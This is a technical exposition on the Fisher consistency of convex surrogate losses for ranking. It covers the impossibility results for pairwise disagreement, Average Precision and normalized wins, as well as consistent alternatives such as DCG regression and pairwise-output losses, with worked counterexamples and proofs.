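Suppose that a fifth of the judges state the full order 1, 2, 3, so they prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3. The other four-fifths state only that they prefer 3 to 1. The majority preferences form a cycle, and the six possible orders have the following losses.

| Order, best first | Preferences contradicted | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 over 2; 1 over 3 | 0.4 |
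| 3, 1, 2 | 1 over 3; 2 over 3 | 0.4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 over 2; 1 over 3; 2 over 3 | 0.6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 over 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 over 3; 3 over 1 | 1.0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 over 2; 3 over 1 | 1.0 |

The best orders are 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2, which rank items 2 and 3 differently. By Theorem 3, a convex loss could be consistent only if there were two best orders that differed only by swapping 2 and 3 as neighbours. Swapping them in 2, 3, 1 gives 3, 2, 1, which is not a best order because its pairwise disagreement is 0.6. In 3, 1, 2, items 2 and 3 are not adjacent. So no convex loss is consistent for pairwise disagreement.

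Items 1 and 2 lead to the same contradiction. Items 1 and 3 do not, because both best orders put 3 above 1. Calauzènes and colleagues write that any two items lead to it, but this slip doesn't affect the theorem, which needs only one pair that does.

For example, the scores (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) give the two best orders, 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2. Their average, (−0.5, 0, 0.5), gives the worse order 3, 2, 1. Any other scores that give the two best orders also have a point on the line segment between them that gives 3, 2, 1. Item 3 stays above item 1 along the whole segment while item 2 moves from the top to the bottom, so item 2 must pass item 3 before it passes item 1, and the order in between is 3, 2, 1.

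Summed over each judge's stated preferences, the logistic loss has its minimum at about (−0.38, 0, 0.38), up to a common shift, and these scores sort the items into the order 3, 2, 1. The failure persists without the exact tie between the two best orders. If slightly more judges prefer 1 to 2 than prefer 2 to 3, the order 3, 1, 2 becomes the only best one, but the scores at the minimum barely move and still sort into 3, 2, 1. The counterexample also works for weights other than 0.8, because the same two orders are best whenever the share of judges who state only "3 beats 1" lies strictly between 2/3 and 1. It extends to longer lists by adding items that every judge places below these three and in the same fixed order.

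In their 2020 paper, Calauzènes and Usunier describe the obstacle as a disconnected set of best orders. A set of orders is connected if one can get from any member to any other by repeatedly swapping neighbours without leaving the set. Here the best orders are 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2. The shortest route between them goes through 3, 2, 1, and the other way round goes through the three orders with the highest disagreement in the table. The proof of Theorem 3 also works with a curved path of δ-minimizers in place of a straight segment. So for this p, a consistent loss must have near-minimizers in at least two regions, with no path of near-minimizers between them.

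### Unrestricted scores and single comparisons

The scores in the 2012 theorem can be any k real numbers, without the sum-to-zero restriction that Cheng and Duchi impose, and the loss may change when the same constant is added to every score. The theorem therefore also covers losses that penalize large scores, such as the linear loss from 2010. Like the logistic loss, the linear loss ranks the items in the counterexample in the order 3, 2, 1.

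The theorem is stated for preference graphs, but the impossibility also holds in the simpler case where each judge compares a single pair. Consistency is easier to achieve in that case, because a consistent loss has to work for every distribution over the allowed graphs, and fewer graphs are allowed. Neither the 2012 paper nor its 2020 sequel spells out the single-comparison result, but one can check it directly.

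Graphs enter the proof of Theorem 2 only through Lemma 7. The lemma's graph in which i beats everyone is not a single comparison, but one can replace it with the k − 1 judgements "i beats j", all equally likely. A ranking then has an expected disagreement of

(number of items above i) / (k − 1),

which again depends only on the rank of i and increases with it. Mixing these distributions with decreasing weights makes any chosen order the only best one, as before. The rest of the proof requires only that there are finitely many possible judgements, and there are k(k − 1). In their 2020 appendix, Calauzènes and Usunier prove a more general version of Theorem 2 that asks for a distribution favouring item i, not a single judgement that does so. The uniform mixture meets that condition.

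The counterexample also has to be rewritten for single comparisons. The arrows 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 1 over 3 each have weight 0.2, and 3 over 1 has weight 0.8. Dividing by the total of 1.4 gives

p_12 = p_23 = p_13 = 1/7, p_31 = 4/7.

All the costs in the table shrink by the same factor, to 2/7 for the two best orders and 3/7 for the order 3, 2, 1. Theorem 3 therefore gives the same contradiction.

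A second argument confirms this using only the theorem itself. If some convex loss were consistent for single comparisons, we could define a graph's loss as the sum of that loss over the graph's arrows, which is also convex. For any distribution over graphs, adding up the weight on each arrow and dividing by the total gives comparison probabilities p_ij. The expected graph loss and the expected disagreement are each that total times their single-comparison counterparts. The summed loss would therefore be consistent for graphs, contradicting the 2012 theorem.

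The impossibility for pairwise disagreement already applies to the kind of data that Cheng and Duchi use, but their theorem has a different target, normalized wins.

### Average Precision and Expected Reciprocal Rank

Calauzènes and colleagues apply the same theorem to two search engine metrics, Average Precision (AP) and Expected Reciprocal Rank (ERR). For both, a judge marks each page as relevant or not instead of comparing pages, and higher values of the metric are better. AP computes, for each relevant page, the share of relevant pages among those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares. ERR models a user who reads from the top. With yes-or-no relevance, the user stops at each relevant page with probability 1/2 and never stops at an irrelevant one. ERR is the expected value of 1 divided by the rank at which the user stops, counting zero if the user never stops.

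Both metrics meet the condition behind Lemma 7, because the metric depends only on the rank of item i when a judgement marks only i as relevant. Theorems 2 and 3 therefore apply. Calauzènes and Usunier illustrate the counterexamples with the query "jaguar". Suppose items 1 and 2 are pages about the car and item 3 is about the animal. Some judges mean the car and mark only items 1 and 2 as relevant, and the rest mean the animal and mark only item 3. The expected values below use a share of animal judges chosen separately for each metric.

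| Order | ERR, 40% mean the animal | AP, 5/13 (about 38%) mean the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Both car pages, then the animal | 0.442 | 0.744 |
| One car page, the animal, the other car page | 0.450 | 0.705 |
| The animal, then both car pages | 0.400 | 0.744 |

Under ERR, a second car page adds little, because a user who wants the car has a good chance of stopping at the first. The best orders are 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. They rank the two car pages in opposite ways, so by Theorem 3 a convex consistent loss would require best orders in which the car pages are neighbours. But the animal page separates them in both best orders. The same happens whenever the share of animal judges is between 1/3 and 1/2.

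Under AP, it is best to keep the car pages together. As the share of animal judges rises past 5/13, the best position for the animal page jumps from last to first. At exactly 5/13, first and last are equally good, and both are better than the middle. Items 1 and 3 appear in opposite order in the best orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2, but no two best orders differ only by swapping these items as neighbours. So no convex loss is consistent for AP either.

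Earlier work had shown this only for a particular family of convex losses. The general result covers SVMmap, a support vector method designed to optimize AP. According to Calauzènes and colleagues, it also covers the convex losses that most participants used in the Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge, where ERR was the official metric. They suggest that abandoning convex losses might improve performance significantly. But the theorem gives no estimate of the gain, and in the ERR example even the worst order scores 0.400, against a best possible 0.450.

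Both search examples depend on strongly correlated relevance marks, because a judge who marks one car page always marks the other and never marks the animal page. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, analyse yes-or-no relevance with independently drawn items. They find that AP averaged over queries then has the same optimal scoring functions as discounted-gain metrics, namely those that sort by probability of relevance. The reason is that swapping two neighbouring pages changes AP only if exactly one of them is relevant, and AP is then higher with the relevant one first. If the marks are independent, the page more likely to be relevant should therefore come first, whatever the other pages are. The same reasoning applies to ERR with yes-or-no marks. With independent marks, fitting each page's relevance by least squares, which is a convex method, therefore produces a best order.

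### Why Discounted Cumulative Gain escapes

Discounted Cumulative Gain (DCG) is another standard search metric, and it does have convex consistent losses. If a judge gives item i the relevance grade y_i, the item contributes 2^(y_i) − 1, divided by a discount that grows with its rank:

DCG = Σ_i (2^(y_i) − 1) / log(1 + rank of i).

Each item's contribution depends only on its own grade and rank. The expected value therefore depends on the grades only through each item's expected gain, the mean of 2^(y_i) − 1, even if the grades of different items are correlated. The best orders are exactly those that sort the items by expected gain. If two best orders disagree about i and j, the two items have equal expected gains, so swapping them when they are adjacent doesn't change the expected value. The condition in Theorem 3 therefore always holds.

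A consistent loss is easy to write down:

φ(s, y) = Σ_i (s_i − (2^(y_i) − 1))².

It is convex, and its expectation is smallest when each score equals the item's expected gain. In the "jaguar" example with 40% animal judges, the expected gains are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so both car pages come first. Variety doesn't raise DCG, since a second car page adds as much gain per judge as the first, apart from the discount for its rank.

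Pu, Lian and colleagues (2025) note in *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* that the softmax loss, widely used for classification and recommendation, is also consistent for DCG. They derive two squared losses from it that keep this property. Pairwise disagreement has no comparable expected gain that works for every distribution. Whether a ranking contradicts "i beats j" depends on the positions of both items, and in the three-item counterexample no single list of numbers sorts into both of the best orders and no others.

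## 2012 to 2020: what more outputs, different targets and restricted noise allow

The 2012 theorem covers models that output one score per item and rank the items by sorting the scores. A model could instead output more numbers and turn them into a ranking by another rule, called a decoder. One could also choose a different target, require the right ranking only on some distributions, or give up convexity.

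### One output per pair

In *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014) define the convex calibration dimension of a task loss as the smallest number of outputs for which some convex surrogate loss, together with some decoder, is Fisher-consistent. The decoder can be any function from outputs to rankings, however slow to compute. The dimension is always finite, because a model can estimate the probability of every possible judgement and then pick the ranking with the lowest expected task loss. But this takes a great many outputs if judges state whole preference graphs, since there are 29,281 such graphs without cycles for just five items.

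Pairwise disagreement needs far fewer. When each judge compares one pair, a ranking's expected cost depends only on the leads d_ij = p_ij − p_ji:

D = ½ (1 − Σ d_ij), summed over the pairs in which i ranks above j.

There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of items, so that many outputs are enough. Ramaswamy and Agarwal also prove that at least k(k − 1)/2 − 2 are necessary, which is more than k when k ≥ 5. For five items, at least eight outputs are necessary, so no convex loss on five scores is consistent for pairwise disagreement, whatever the decoder.

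A counting argument shows why. Suppose a differentiable convex loss has m outputs, and let all comparison probabilities be equal, so that every lead is zero and every ranking is equally good. Let the output vector u minimize the expected loss. The m partial derivatives of the expected loss are zero at u, which gives m linear equations in the comparison probabilities. Because the loss is convex, u also minimizes the expected loss for any other comparison probabilities that satisfy these equations.

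If m is smaller than k(k − 1)/2, there are too few equations to force every lead to be zero. Some small change in p therefore keeps u optimal but makes at least one lead nonzero, and the opposite change keeps u optimal and reverses every lead. The decoder returns the same ranking for u, so that ranking would have to be best in both cases. Reversing the leads turns the best rankings into the worst, so all rankings would have to give the same expected loss. But swapping two neighbours changes the expected loss by their lead, so every lead would have to be zero, which contradicts the nonzero lead.

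The count gives exactly k(k − 1)/2. The published lower bound is two less because its proof uses two general inequalities that each lose one. Ramaswamy and Agarwal's main theorem implies the same exact value, and it also covers losses with kinks or without a minimum. Four items therefore need six outputs, so four scores are too few. Three items need only three outputs, so the 2012 counterexample works because the ranking must come from sorting the scores, not because there are too few of them.

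Ramaswamy, Agarwal and Tewari, in *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Low-Rank Loss Matrices*, give an explicit loss of this kind. For convenience it has one output u_ij for each ordered pair. For the judgement "i beats j", the loss is

φ(u, (i, j)) = (u_ij − 1)² + the sum of u_ab² over all other ordered pairs (a, b).

The expected surrogate loss is smallest when every output u_ab equals the true probability p_ab. The decoder then chooses the ranking with the least disagreement, using the outputs in place of the true probabilities. Because there are finitely many rankings, the decoder always chooses an optimal one when the outputs are close enough to the true probabilities.

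In the 2012 counterexample for single comparisons, the leads of 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 are 1/7, 1/7 and 3/7. A small change in these leads can move the best order from 2, 3, 1 to 3, 1, 2. With more outputs, the decoder can switch directly between these orders after a slight change in the outputs, whereas item scores that change continuously have to pass through a worse order on the way.

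Training is now easy, but to produce a ranking the decoder has to solve the weighted version of minimum feedback arc set, which is NP-hard. With three items it can compare all six orders, but ten items have more than 3.6 million.

Normalized wins, the target of the 2025 theorem, avoid this difficulty. The same squared loss estimates every p_ij, and computing the matrix C, summing each row and sorting takes only about k² operations. If every item sometimes loses, the row sums change continuously with p, so accurate enough estimates give the right order. The row sums give one score per item, but the loss is convex in the estimates of p_ij, not in the row sums.

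The condition that every item sometimes loses is necessary. Suppose p_12 = p_31 = 0.3 and p_21 = p_32 = 0.2, so that item 3 never loses. By definition, items 1 and 2 then share item 3's column equally, and the row sums are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. If item 2 beats item 3 just once in a million judgements, item 2 gets the whole column. The row sums become about 0.6, 1.4 and 1.0, which reverses the order. No surrogate loss, convex or not, can reproduce this jump, because a tiny change in p cannot give the lowest expected surrogate loss to an order that did not have it before. For normalized wins, convexity therefore matters only where every item sometimes loses.

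| Target | What convex training estimates | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| DCG | k expected gains | Sort |
| Normalized wins | k(k − 1) comparison probabilities | Compute C, add up rows, sort |
| Pairwise disagreement | k(k − 1)/2 leads | NP-hard |
| Average Precision | k(k + 1)/2 averages, one per item and one per pair | Probably NP-hard |

The last entry is a conjecture. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that decoding for Average Precision is a quadratic assignment problem, and most problems of that type are NP-hard.

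### Targets that regression can reach

If the model must sort k scores, whether a consistent convex loss exists depends on the target. In 2020 Calauzènes and Usunier found exactly which targets allow one. They start from the simplest method, which gives each item a number u_i(y), its utility, when the judgement is y, and fits the scores by least squares:

φ(s, y) = Σ_i (s_i − u_i(y))².

The expected loss is smallest when each score equals the item's expected utility. Regression is therefore consistent if sorting by expected utility gives an optimal order for every distribution.

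They prove that such a utility exists if and only if, for every distribution, the set of best orders is connected by swaps of neighbours. The theorem assumes that the task loss treats all items alike and that, for each item, some distribution makes the loss depend only on that item's rank. The argument from 2012 proves that connectedness is necessary, but proving that it is sufficient is much harder.

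So if any convex loss is consistent for a target, least-squares regression is too. By the 2012 argument, a consistent convex loss exists only if the best orders are always connected, in which case a utility also exists. More elaborate convex methods, such as support vector machines that predict whole rankings, may need less data, but with unlimited data they solve no ranking task that regression cannot. Utilities exist for DCG, for the share of relevant items among the first K, and for Spearman's measure, which squares the differences between predicted and true ranks. No utility exists for Average Precision, Expected Reciprocal Rank or pairwise disagreement.

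The theorem also comes with a formula. If a target has any utility, then minus the total task loss over all orders that put item i first is one:

u_i(y) = −Σ L(y, σ), summed over the orders σ with i first.

For pairwise disagreement, every order with a first agrees with the judgement "a beats b", every order with b first contradicts it, and half the orders with another item first contradict it. After rescaling, the utility is therefore 1 for a, −1 for b and 0 for every other item, so an item's expected utility is its net wins. By the 2020 theorem, if any convex loss were consistent for pairwise disagreement, sorting by net wins would be consistent too. But in the running example, sorting by net wins gives the order 1, 3, 2, which has a disagreement of 0.40, while the best order has 0.16. This proves the impossibility again.

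A small change to the target makes a consistent convex surrogate possible. Suppose the task loss for "i beats j" is the rank of i minus the rank of j, which measures how far the winner is below the loser, not just whether it is below. The expected loss is then the sum of each item's net wins times its rank, and sorting by net wins minimizes it. Regression and the linear loss from 2010 are both consistent for this target.

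Targets without a utility are also harder to optimize directly. When a utility exists, swapping neighbouring items can turn any starting order into a best one without ever increasing the expected task loss. Without one, the search can get stuck. Calauzènes and Usunier drew random distributions for Expected Reciprocal Rank and counted the orders that no single swap of neighbours improves. With eight items, nearly 70% of the distributions had several such orders, and some had as many as 23.

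### Why single-label losses work for relevance marks

Pairwise disagreement is much easier to handle if judges can state only certain kinds of preference. In multilabel ranking, the items are labels, such as the topics of an article, and each judgement marks every label as relevant or not, so every relevant label beats every irrelevant one. The task loss is still pairwise disagreement, usually divided by the number of relevant-irrelevant pairs.

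Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012), in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, base their method on a simple identity. Let Y_i be 1 if label i is relevant and 0 otherwise. Then

P(Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) − P(Y_i = 0, Y_j = 1) = P(Y_i = 1) − P(Y_j = 1),

because adding the probability that both are relevant to each term on the left gives the right side. The lead of i over j is therefore the difference between two numbers, one for each label. The majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and sorting the labels by their probability of relevance gives a best order. This holds even if the marks are strongly dependent. When the task loss weights some judgements more than others, weighted sums replace the probabilities.

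Training a separate classifier for each label is therefore enough. With the logistic loss, each label's score is the log-odds that the label is relevant, which increase with the probability of relevance. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that this method is consistent and that its excess ranking loss is at most a constant times the square root of its excess logistic loss.

Earlier, Gao and Zhou had shown that the usual pairwise losses fail in this setting. Suppose only label 1 is relevant in 40% of judgements, labels 1 and 2 in 32%, and only label 3 in 28%. The probabilities of relevance are 0.72, 0.32 and 0.28, so the best order is 1, 2, 3. A separate logistic loss for each label gives the scores 0.94, −0.75 and −0.94, which are in the right order. But the pairwise logistic loss is smallest at s_1 − s_2 ≈ 1.61 and s_2 − s_3 ≈ −0.31, which ranks label 3 above label 2.

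As in the 2010 counterexample, the pairwise loss lets label 1 affect the order of labels 2 and 3. With separate losses, each score depends only on its own label's probability.

In simulations by Dembczyński and colleagues, separate logistic classifiers did slightly but consistently better than the pairwise logistic loss when the labels were dependent, and about equally well when they were independent. The separate classifiers also did better on three of five benchmark datasets. The clearest difference was on the largest dataset, with 101 labels, where their ranking loss was 0.047, compared with 0.061 for the pairwise method.

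### Consistency under the Bradley–Terry model and weaker conditions

Under the Bradley–Terry model, sorting by the model's scores minimizes pairwise disagreement, because each item beats every lower-scoring one more often than not. Minimizing the logistic loss recovers this order. The expected loss for a pair is smallest when the gap between the two scores equals the log-odds of the comparison. The model assumes that these gaps add up, so the log-odds of item 1 beating item 3 are the log-odds of 1 beating 2 plus those of 2 beating 3. A single score vector can therefore minimize the loss for every pair at once, however unevenly judges compare the pairs. The exponential loss works for the same reason, with all gaps half as large.

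The hinge loss doesn't have this property. If one item wins more than half of the comparisons in a pair, but not all of them, the expected hinge loss for that pair is smallest when the score gap is exactly 1. Three items can't all have this gap, because gaps of 1 between items 1 and 2 and between items 2 and 3 give a gap of 2 between items 1 and 3. Suppose that judges compare each pair equally often and that 1 beats 2 in 55% of comparisons, 2 beats 3 in 52.5%, and 1 beats 3 in about 57.5%, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. The expected hinge loss then has its only minimum at s_1 − s_2 = 1 and s_2 = s_3. This minimum ties items 2 and 3, so the hinge loss isn't consistent for pairwise disagreement even on Bradley–Terry data where every pair is compared equally often.

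Sorting by net wins can fail when the comparisons are uneven. Suppose half the judgements compare item 1 with item 2, and item 1 wins 60% of them, while the other half compare item 2 with item 3, and item 2 wins 90%. These data fit the Bradley–Terry model with scores in the order 1, 2, 3. The net wins are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.4, which puts item 2 first because item 1 was never compared with the weakest item. The linear loss from 2010 gives the same wrong order.

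*A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* compares several algorithms under three increasingly general conditions and derives how many comparisons each needs to recover an optimal ranking exactly. Two further methods, least squares and rank centrality, succeed under the Bradley–Terry model. Least squares, also known as HodgeRank, fits score differences to the pairwise data. Rank centrality, which is related to Google's PageRank, runs a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners and ranks the items by how often the walk visits them.

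Rank centrality works because its random walk visits higher-scoring items more often. If h_i is the exponential of item i's score, then i beats j with probability h_i / (h_i + h_j). At j, the walk picks another item uniformly at random and, if it picks i, moves there with that probability. If the walk is at each item with probability proportional to h, it moves from j to i as often as from i to j, since both frequencies are proportional to h_i h_j / (h_i + h_j). These proportions are therefore stable.

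Maximum likelihood and the version of the Borda count need only the paper's weaker low-noise condition. A new algorithm based on support vector machines, different from the ranking SVM, succeeds under a still more general condition.

A loss with one output per pair can be consistent whenever the majority preferences contain no cycle. Repeatedly taking an item that loses to none of those left then gives a best order. Small estimation errors can create false cycles through tied pairs, but deleting the weakest estimated majorities until no cycle remains removes them. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an efficient decoder for this loss and show that it works on a larger set of distributions than their losses with one score per item. For example, it correctly ranks the 2010 logistic counterexample, where both the logistic loss and net wins fail.

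### Non-convex losses

If the surrogate need not be convex, consistent losses exist for every target that meets the conditions of the 2020 theorem, even when items are ranked by sorting one score per item. Calauzènes and Usunier construct one by using the scores to draw a random order from the Plackett–Luce model, which picks item i first with probability proportional to e^(s_i), then picks each later item from those remaining in the same way. The surrogate loss is the expected task loss of this random order.

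For pairwise disagreement, this loss has a simple form. The model places j above i with probability σ(s_j − s_i), so the loss for "i beats j" is

φ(s, (i, j)) = 1 − σ(s_i − s_j).

The logistic loss is −log σ(s_i − s_j), so the two losses differ only in the logarithm. Without the logarithm, the loss for one judgement never exceeds 1, and a pair on which all judges agree cannot pull the scores apart indefinitely while worsening the fit to other pairs.

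The loss is consistent because sorting the scores gives the most probable Plackett–Luce order, whose probability is at least 1/k! since there are k! orders. If every order that isn't best has an expected ranking loss at least Δ above the minimum, scores that sort into such an order have an expected surrogate loss at least Δ/k! above its infimum. Scores that get closer than this must therefore sort into a best order. But for ten items, 1/k! is less than three in ten million, so the guarantee may apply only extremely close to the infimum.

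Training is still computationally hard, because the infimum of the expected surrogate loss equals the lowest possible disagreement, and computing it accurately solves the same NP-hard problem as before. Gradient descent can also stop at an order that isn't the best. In the 2012 counterexample for single comparisons, the orders 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 both have a disagreement of 2/7, or about 0.286. Any continuous path of scores from one to the other passes through a point where the expected surrogate loss is at least 5/14, or about 0.357. If slightly more judgements favour 2 over 3 than 1 over 2, only 2, 3, 1 is best, but gradient descent that starts close enough to 3, 1, 2 will still end there.

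Other non-convex losses have the same problem. Calauzènes and Usunier prove that if a target has no utility, every consistent loss that is bounded and has bounded slope has such traps, and not just for a few exceptional distributions. When they ran gradient descent on the smoothed versions of Average Precision and Expected Reciprocal Rank, it sometimes got stuck.

They also prove a limit on how smooth the scoring function can be. As the input changes gradually, the best order may jump between two orders that are not neighbours. For some such problems, a scoring function can approach the lowest expected loss only by changing more and more abruptly with the input. With the squared loss and one output per pair, however, the best outputs are the comparison probabilities, which change as smoothly as the data do.

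One can also accept an inconsistent convex loss and ask how large its error can be. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, use a calibration function H(ε), the smallest excess surrogate loss possible when the excess task loss is at least ε. They call a loss consistent up to level η if H(ε) is positive for every ε above η. Ordinary Fisher consistency is the case η = 0.

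The number of stochastic gradient steps that guarantees an excess task loss of at most ε also depends on H. It grows as 1/H(ε)² and is impractically large for some consistent losses. Struminsky and colleagues find that in classification with a tree of classes, a loss with a higher η can reach its own limit much faster. They also apply the measure to Average Precision with fewer outputs than consistency requires. An inconsistent convex loss with a small η can therefore be the better choice when data or computing time is limited.

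## 2025: the impossibility proof for single comparisons

Convex losses fail for minimizing pairwise disagreement, which is NP-hard. In September 2025 Cheng and Duchi showed that they also fail for ranking by normalized wins, which is easy to compute, so computational hardness can't be the only reason they fail. Their Proposition 1 assumes one comparison per training instance and scores that sum to zero. With three or more items, no surrogate loss that is convex in the scores is then Fisher-consistent for ranking by normalized wins.

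Computing normalized wins from the comparison probabilities takes only about k² operations. A convex loss that recovered this order would not solve any NP-hard problem, so the 2010 complexity argument gives no reason to expect a failure here.

The 2012 theorem doesn't cover this target either. Calauzènes and colleagues assume a task loss that gives each ranking a penalty for each judgement and averages the penalties. Normalized wins can't be written as such an average, because they divide each p_ij by the total probability that j loses. The obstacle from 2012, a disconnected set of best orders, also can't arise here. The best orders under normalized wins sort the items by their row sums, with tied items in any order, so swapping tied neighbours leads from any best order to any other. The 2025 proof instead uses a large family of distributions on which all the items tie.

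This target jumps when some item never loses. No surrogate loss can match those jumps, which is enough to prove the proposition as stated. Cheng and Duchi's proof centres on a different failure, which is more informative because it occurs where every item sometimes loses and the target changes continuously.

### Every full cycle is a tie

Suppose that item 1 only ever beats item 2, item 2 only ever beats item 3, and so on up to item k, which only ever beats item 1. Let q_l be the probability of the judgement in which item l wins. These probabilities are positive and add up to 1, but are otherwise arbitrary.

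Each item loses to exactly one other item, which accounts for all of its losses, so every column of the matrix C contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each item also beats exactly one other item, so every row contains a single 1. All k items therefore have normalized wins of 1, whatever the weights.

The running example is close to a full cycle. If the 6% of judgements for 3 over 2 went to 3 over 1 instead, the only judgements would be 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, with weights 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. The normalized wins would then be 1, 1 and 1, as they would with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. No order is wrong at a full cycle, so every score vector has a task loss of zero there.

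### A small change can produce any order

The proof next shows that, for any full cycle and any order of the items, there are distributions arbitrarily close to the cycle for which that order is the only correct one.

Cheng and Duchi choose numbers v_1 > v_2 > … > v_k > 0. They add v_i/n to every comparison probability in the row of the item that should rank ith, rescale so the total is 1, and let n grow. This construction does not always give the intended order. One counterexample has three items in a cycle with equal weights, v = (1, 0.1, 0.05), and the intended order 1, 2, 3. With n = 100, the normalized wins are about 1.028, 0.974 and 0.998, so the order is 1, 3, 2. A larger n brings all three values closer to 1 but doesn't change their order.

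The trouble is that extra wins for one item reduce another item's share of a third item's losses. Here item 1 gains some wins over item 3, which had lost only to item 2. Item 2's share of item 3's losses falls by more than its own small bonus adds. With equal weights and large n, the construction gives the order 1, 2, 3 only if v_2 is greater than the average of v_1 and v_3.

The repair is to leave each item's total probability of losing unchanged and alter only who inflicts the losses. Number the items in the desired order, so that item i has the number v_i, and let V be the sum of all the v's. Define

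D_ij = v_i / (V − v_j) for i ≠ j, and D_ii = 0.

Each column of D adds up to 1. It describes a world in which, whenever j loses, the winner is one of the other items, chosen with probability proportional to its v. Now replace C by

(1 − ε) C + ε D

for a small positive ε. To get the new comparison probabilities, multiply each column by the unchanged probability that its item loses. They still add up to 1, and they approach the full cycle as ε goes to zero. The normalized wins of item i become

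1 − ε + ε r_i, where r_i = Σ v_i / (V − v_j), summed over all j other than i.

It remains to check that a larger v gives a larger r. Let v_a > v_b. For any third item j, item a receives v_a / (V − v_j) of j's losses in D, which is more than the v_b / (V − v_j) that item b receives. For the losses that a and b inflict on each other, the comparison is between v_a / (V − v_b) and v_b / (V − v_a). Cross-multiplying, the first is larger if v_a(V − v_a) exceeds v_b(V − v_b), and the difference between these is

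(v_a − v_b)(V − v_a − v_b).

Both factors are positive, the second because there is at least one more item, so r_a > r_b and the items rank in the desired order for every positive ε. With v = (1, 0.1, 0.05), the values of r are about 1.86, 0.76 and 0.38, so the items rank 1, 2, 3, as intended.

The theorem still holds because the rest of the proof requires only that an arbitrarily small change can produce any given strict order. The repaired construction provides such a change for every full cycle and every order.

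### Equal scores must minimize the loss at a full cycle

Assume, for contradiction, that φ is convex and Fisher-consistent. Pick an order and apply the construction for it. For every positive ε, the score vector that minimizes the expected surrogate loss must put the items in this order. Let ε go to zero. Cheng and Duchi use the sum-to-zero restriction to show that these minimizers stay bounded, so a subsequence converges. Because a convex function that is finite everywhere is continuous, the limit minimizes the expected loss at the full cycle.

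Strict inequalities can become equalities in the limit, so if the order was 1, 2, 3, the limit satisfies s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ s_3. The same reasoning applies to all k! orders. At the full cycle, the set S of minimizers therefore contains, for each order, a vector whose scores follow that order, possibly with ties. S is convex and closed because the expected loss is convex and continuous.

Such a set must contain the zero vector, which gives every item the same score. The three-item case shows why. The score vectors that sum to zero form a plane, and the lines s_1 = s_2, s_2 = s_3 and s_1 = s_3 divide it into six equal wedges that meet at zero, one for each order of the items. A closed convex set that doesn't contain zero lies strictly on one side of some line through zero. The other side contains at least two whole wedges, so the set doesn't intersect them.

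The same idea works for any number of items. Suppose S does not contain zero, and let w be the point of S nearest to zero. Then

Σ w_i s_i ≥ Σ w_i² > 0 for every s in S,

because otherwise moving from w a little way towards s would lead to a point of S even closer to zero. Now choose the order that ranks the items from the smallest w_i to the largest. S contains a vector s that follows this order, so the items with larger w_i have smaller or equal s_i. For every pair of items,

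(w_i − w_j)(s_i − s_j) ≤ 0.

Adding this up over all i and j gives Chebyshev's sum inequality:

k Σ w_i s_i ≤ (Σ w_i)(Σ s_i).

The right side is zero because the scores sum to zero, so Σ w_i s_i is at most zero. This contradicts the inequality above, so S contains zero.

Cheng and Duchi prove this step by induction on the number of items. With two items, S contains a vector (a, −a) and a vector (−b, b), where a and b are nonnegative, and the segment between them passes through zero. With k items, they first take the vectors in S that put item k last. By the induction hypothesis, some weighted average of these vectors gives the other k − 1 items the same score, which is zero or more because item k scores no higher and all the scores sum to zero. They then do the same with the vectors that put item k first, where the common score of the others is zero or less. Both averages lie on the same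 line through zero, on opposite sides of zero or at zero itself, so the segment between them contains zero.

The limit step used convexity to make the loss continuous. This step uses convexity more directly, because a loss that is continuous but not convex could have a separate minimizer in each wedge without having one at zero.

### From the cycle to a single judgement

At every full cycle, equal scores minimize the expected surrogate loss. Written out, this means that for every score vector s and all positive weights q,

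Σ q_l φ(0, (l, l+1)) ≤ Σ q_l φ(s, (l, l+1)),

where the item after k is item 1. Keep s fixed and let q_1 approach 1, so that all the other weights approach zero. The inequality becomes

φ(0, (1, 2)) ≤ φ(s, (1, 2)).

So equal scores minimize the loss for the single judgement "1 beats 2". Cheng and Duchi reach the same conclusion using subgradients, which generalize slopes to functions with kinks, but taking the limit of the inequality is enough. The same argument applies to every other judgement "i beats j", because renumbering the items gives a full cycle that contains it. Equal scores therefore minimize the loss for every possible judgement.

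The expected surrogate loss for any distribution is a weighted sum of these losses, so equal scores minimize it as well. But equal scores tie every item, and a tie counts as an error whenever two items have different normalized wins. In the running example, the normalized wins are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so the zero vector has a task loss of 1 even though it minimizes the expected surrogate loss. Some other score vectors have a task loss of 0. This contradicts Fisher consistency and completes the proof.

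Because the target ignores the weights in a cycle, equal scores would have to minimize any consistent convex loss, even when 99.9% of the judgements are "1 beats 2". Training could then minimize the loss without separating any two items.

### The logistic loss reverses the target order

The theorem guarantees that each convex loss fails for some distribution. The logistic loss fails on the running example, where its minimizer, with the scores summing to zero, is about (1.21, −0.43, −0.78).

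| Answer | Probability of winning a judgement | Normalized wins | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.1 | −0.78 |

The logistic order is 1, 2, 3, the exact reverse of the target order 3, 2, 1. The minimum expected logistic loss is about 0.52, but no score vector in the target order gets below log 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss at equal scores. Moving from equal scores in any direction that puts answer 3 first and answer 1 last raises the expected loss at first, and because the loss is convex, it never comes back down.

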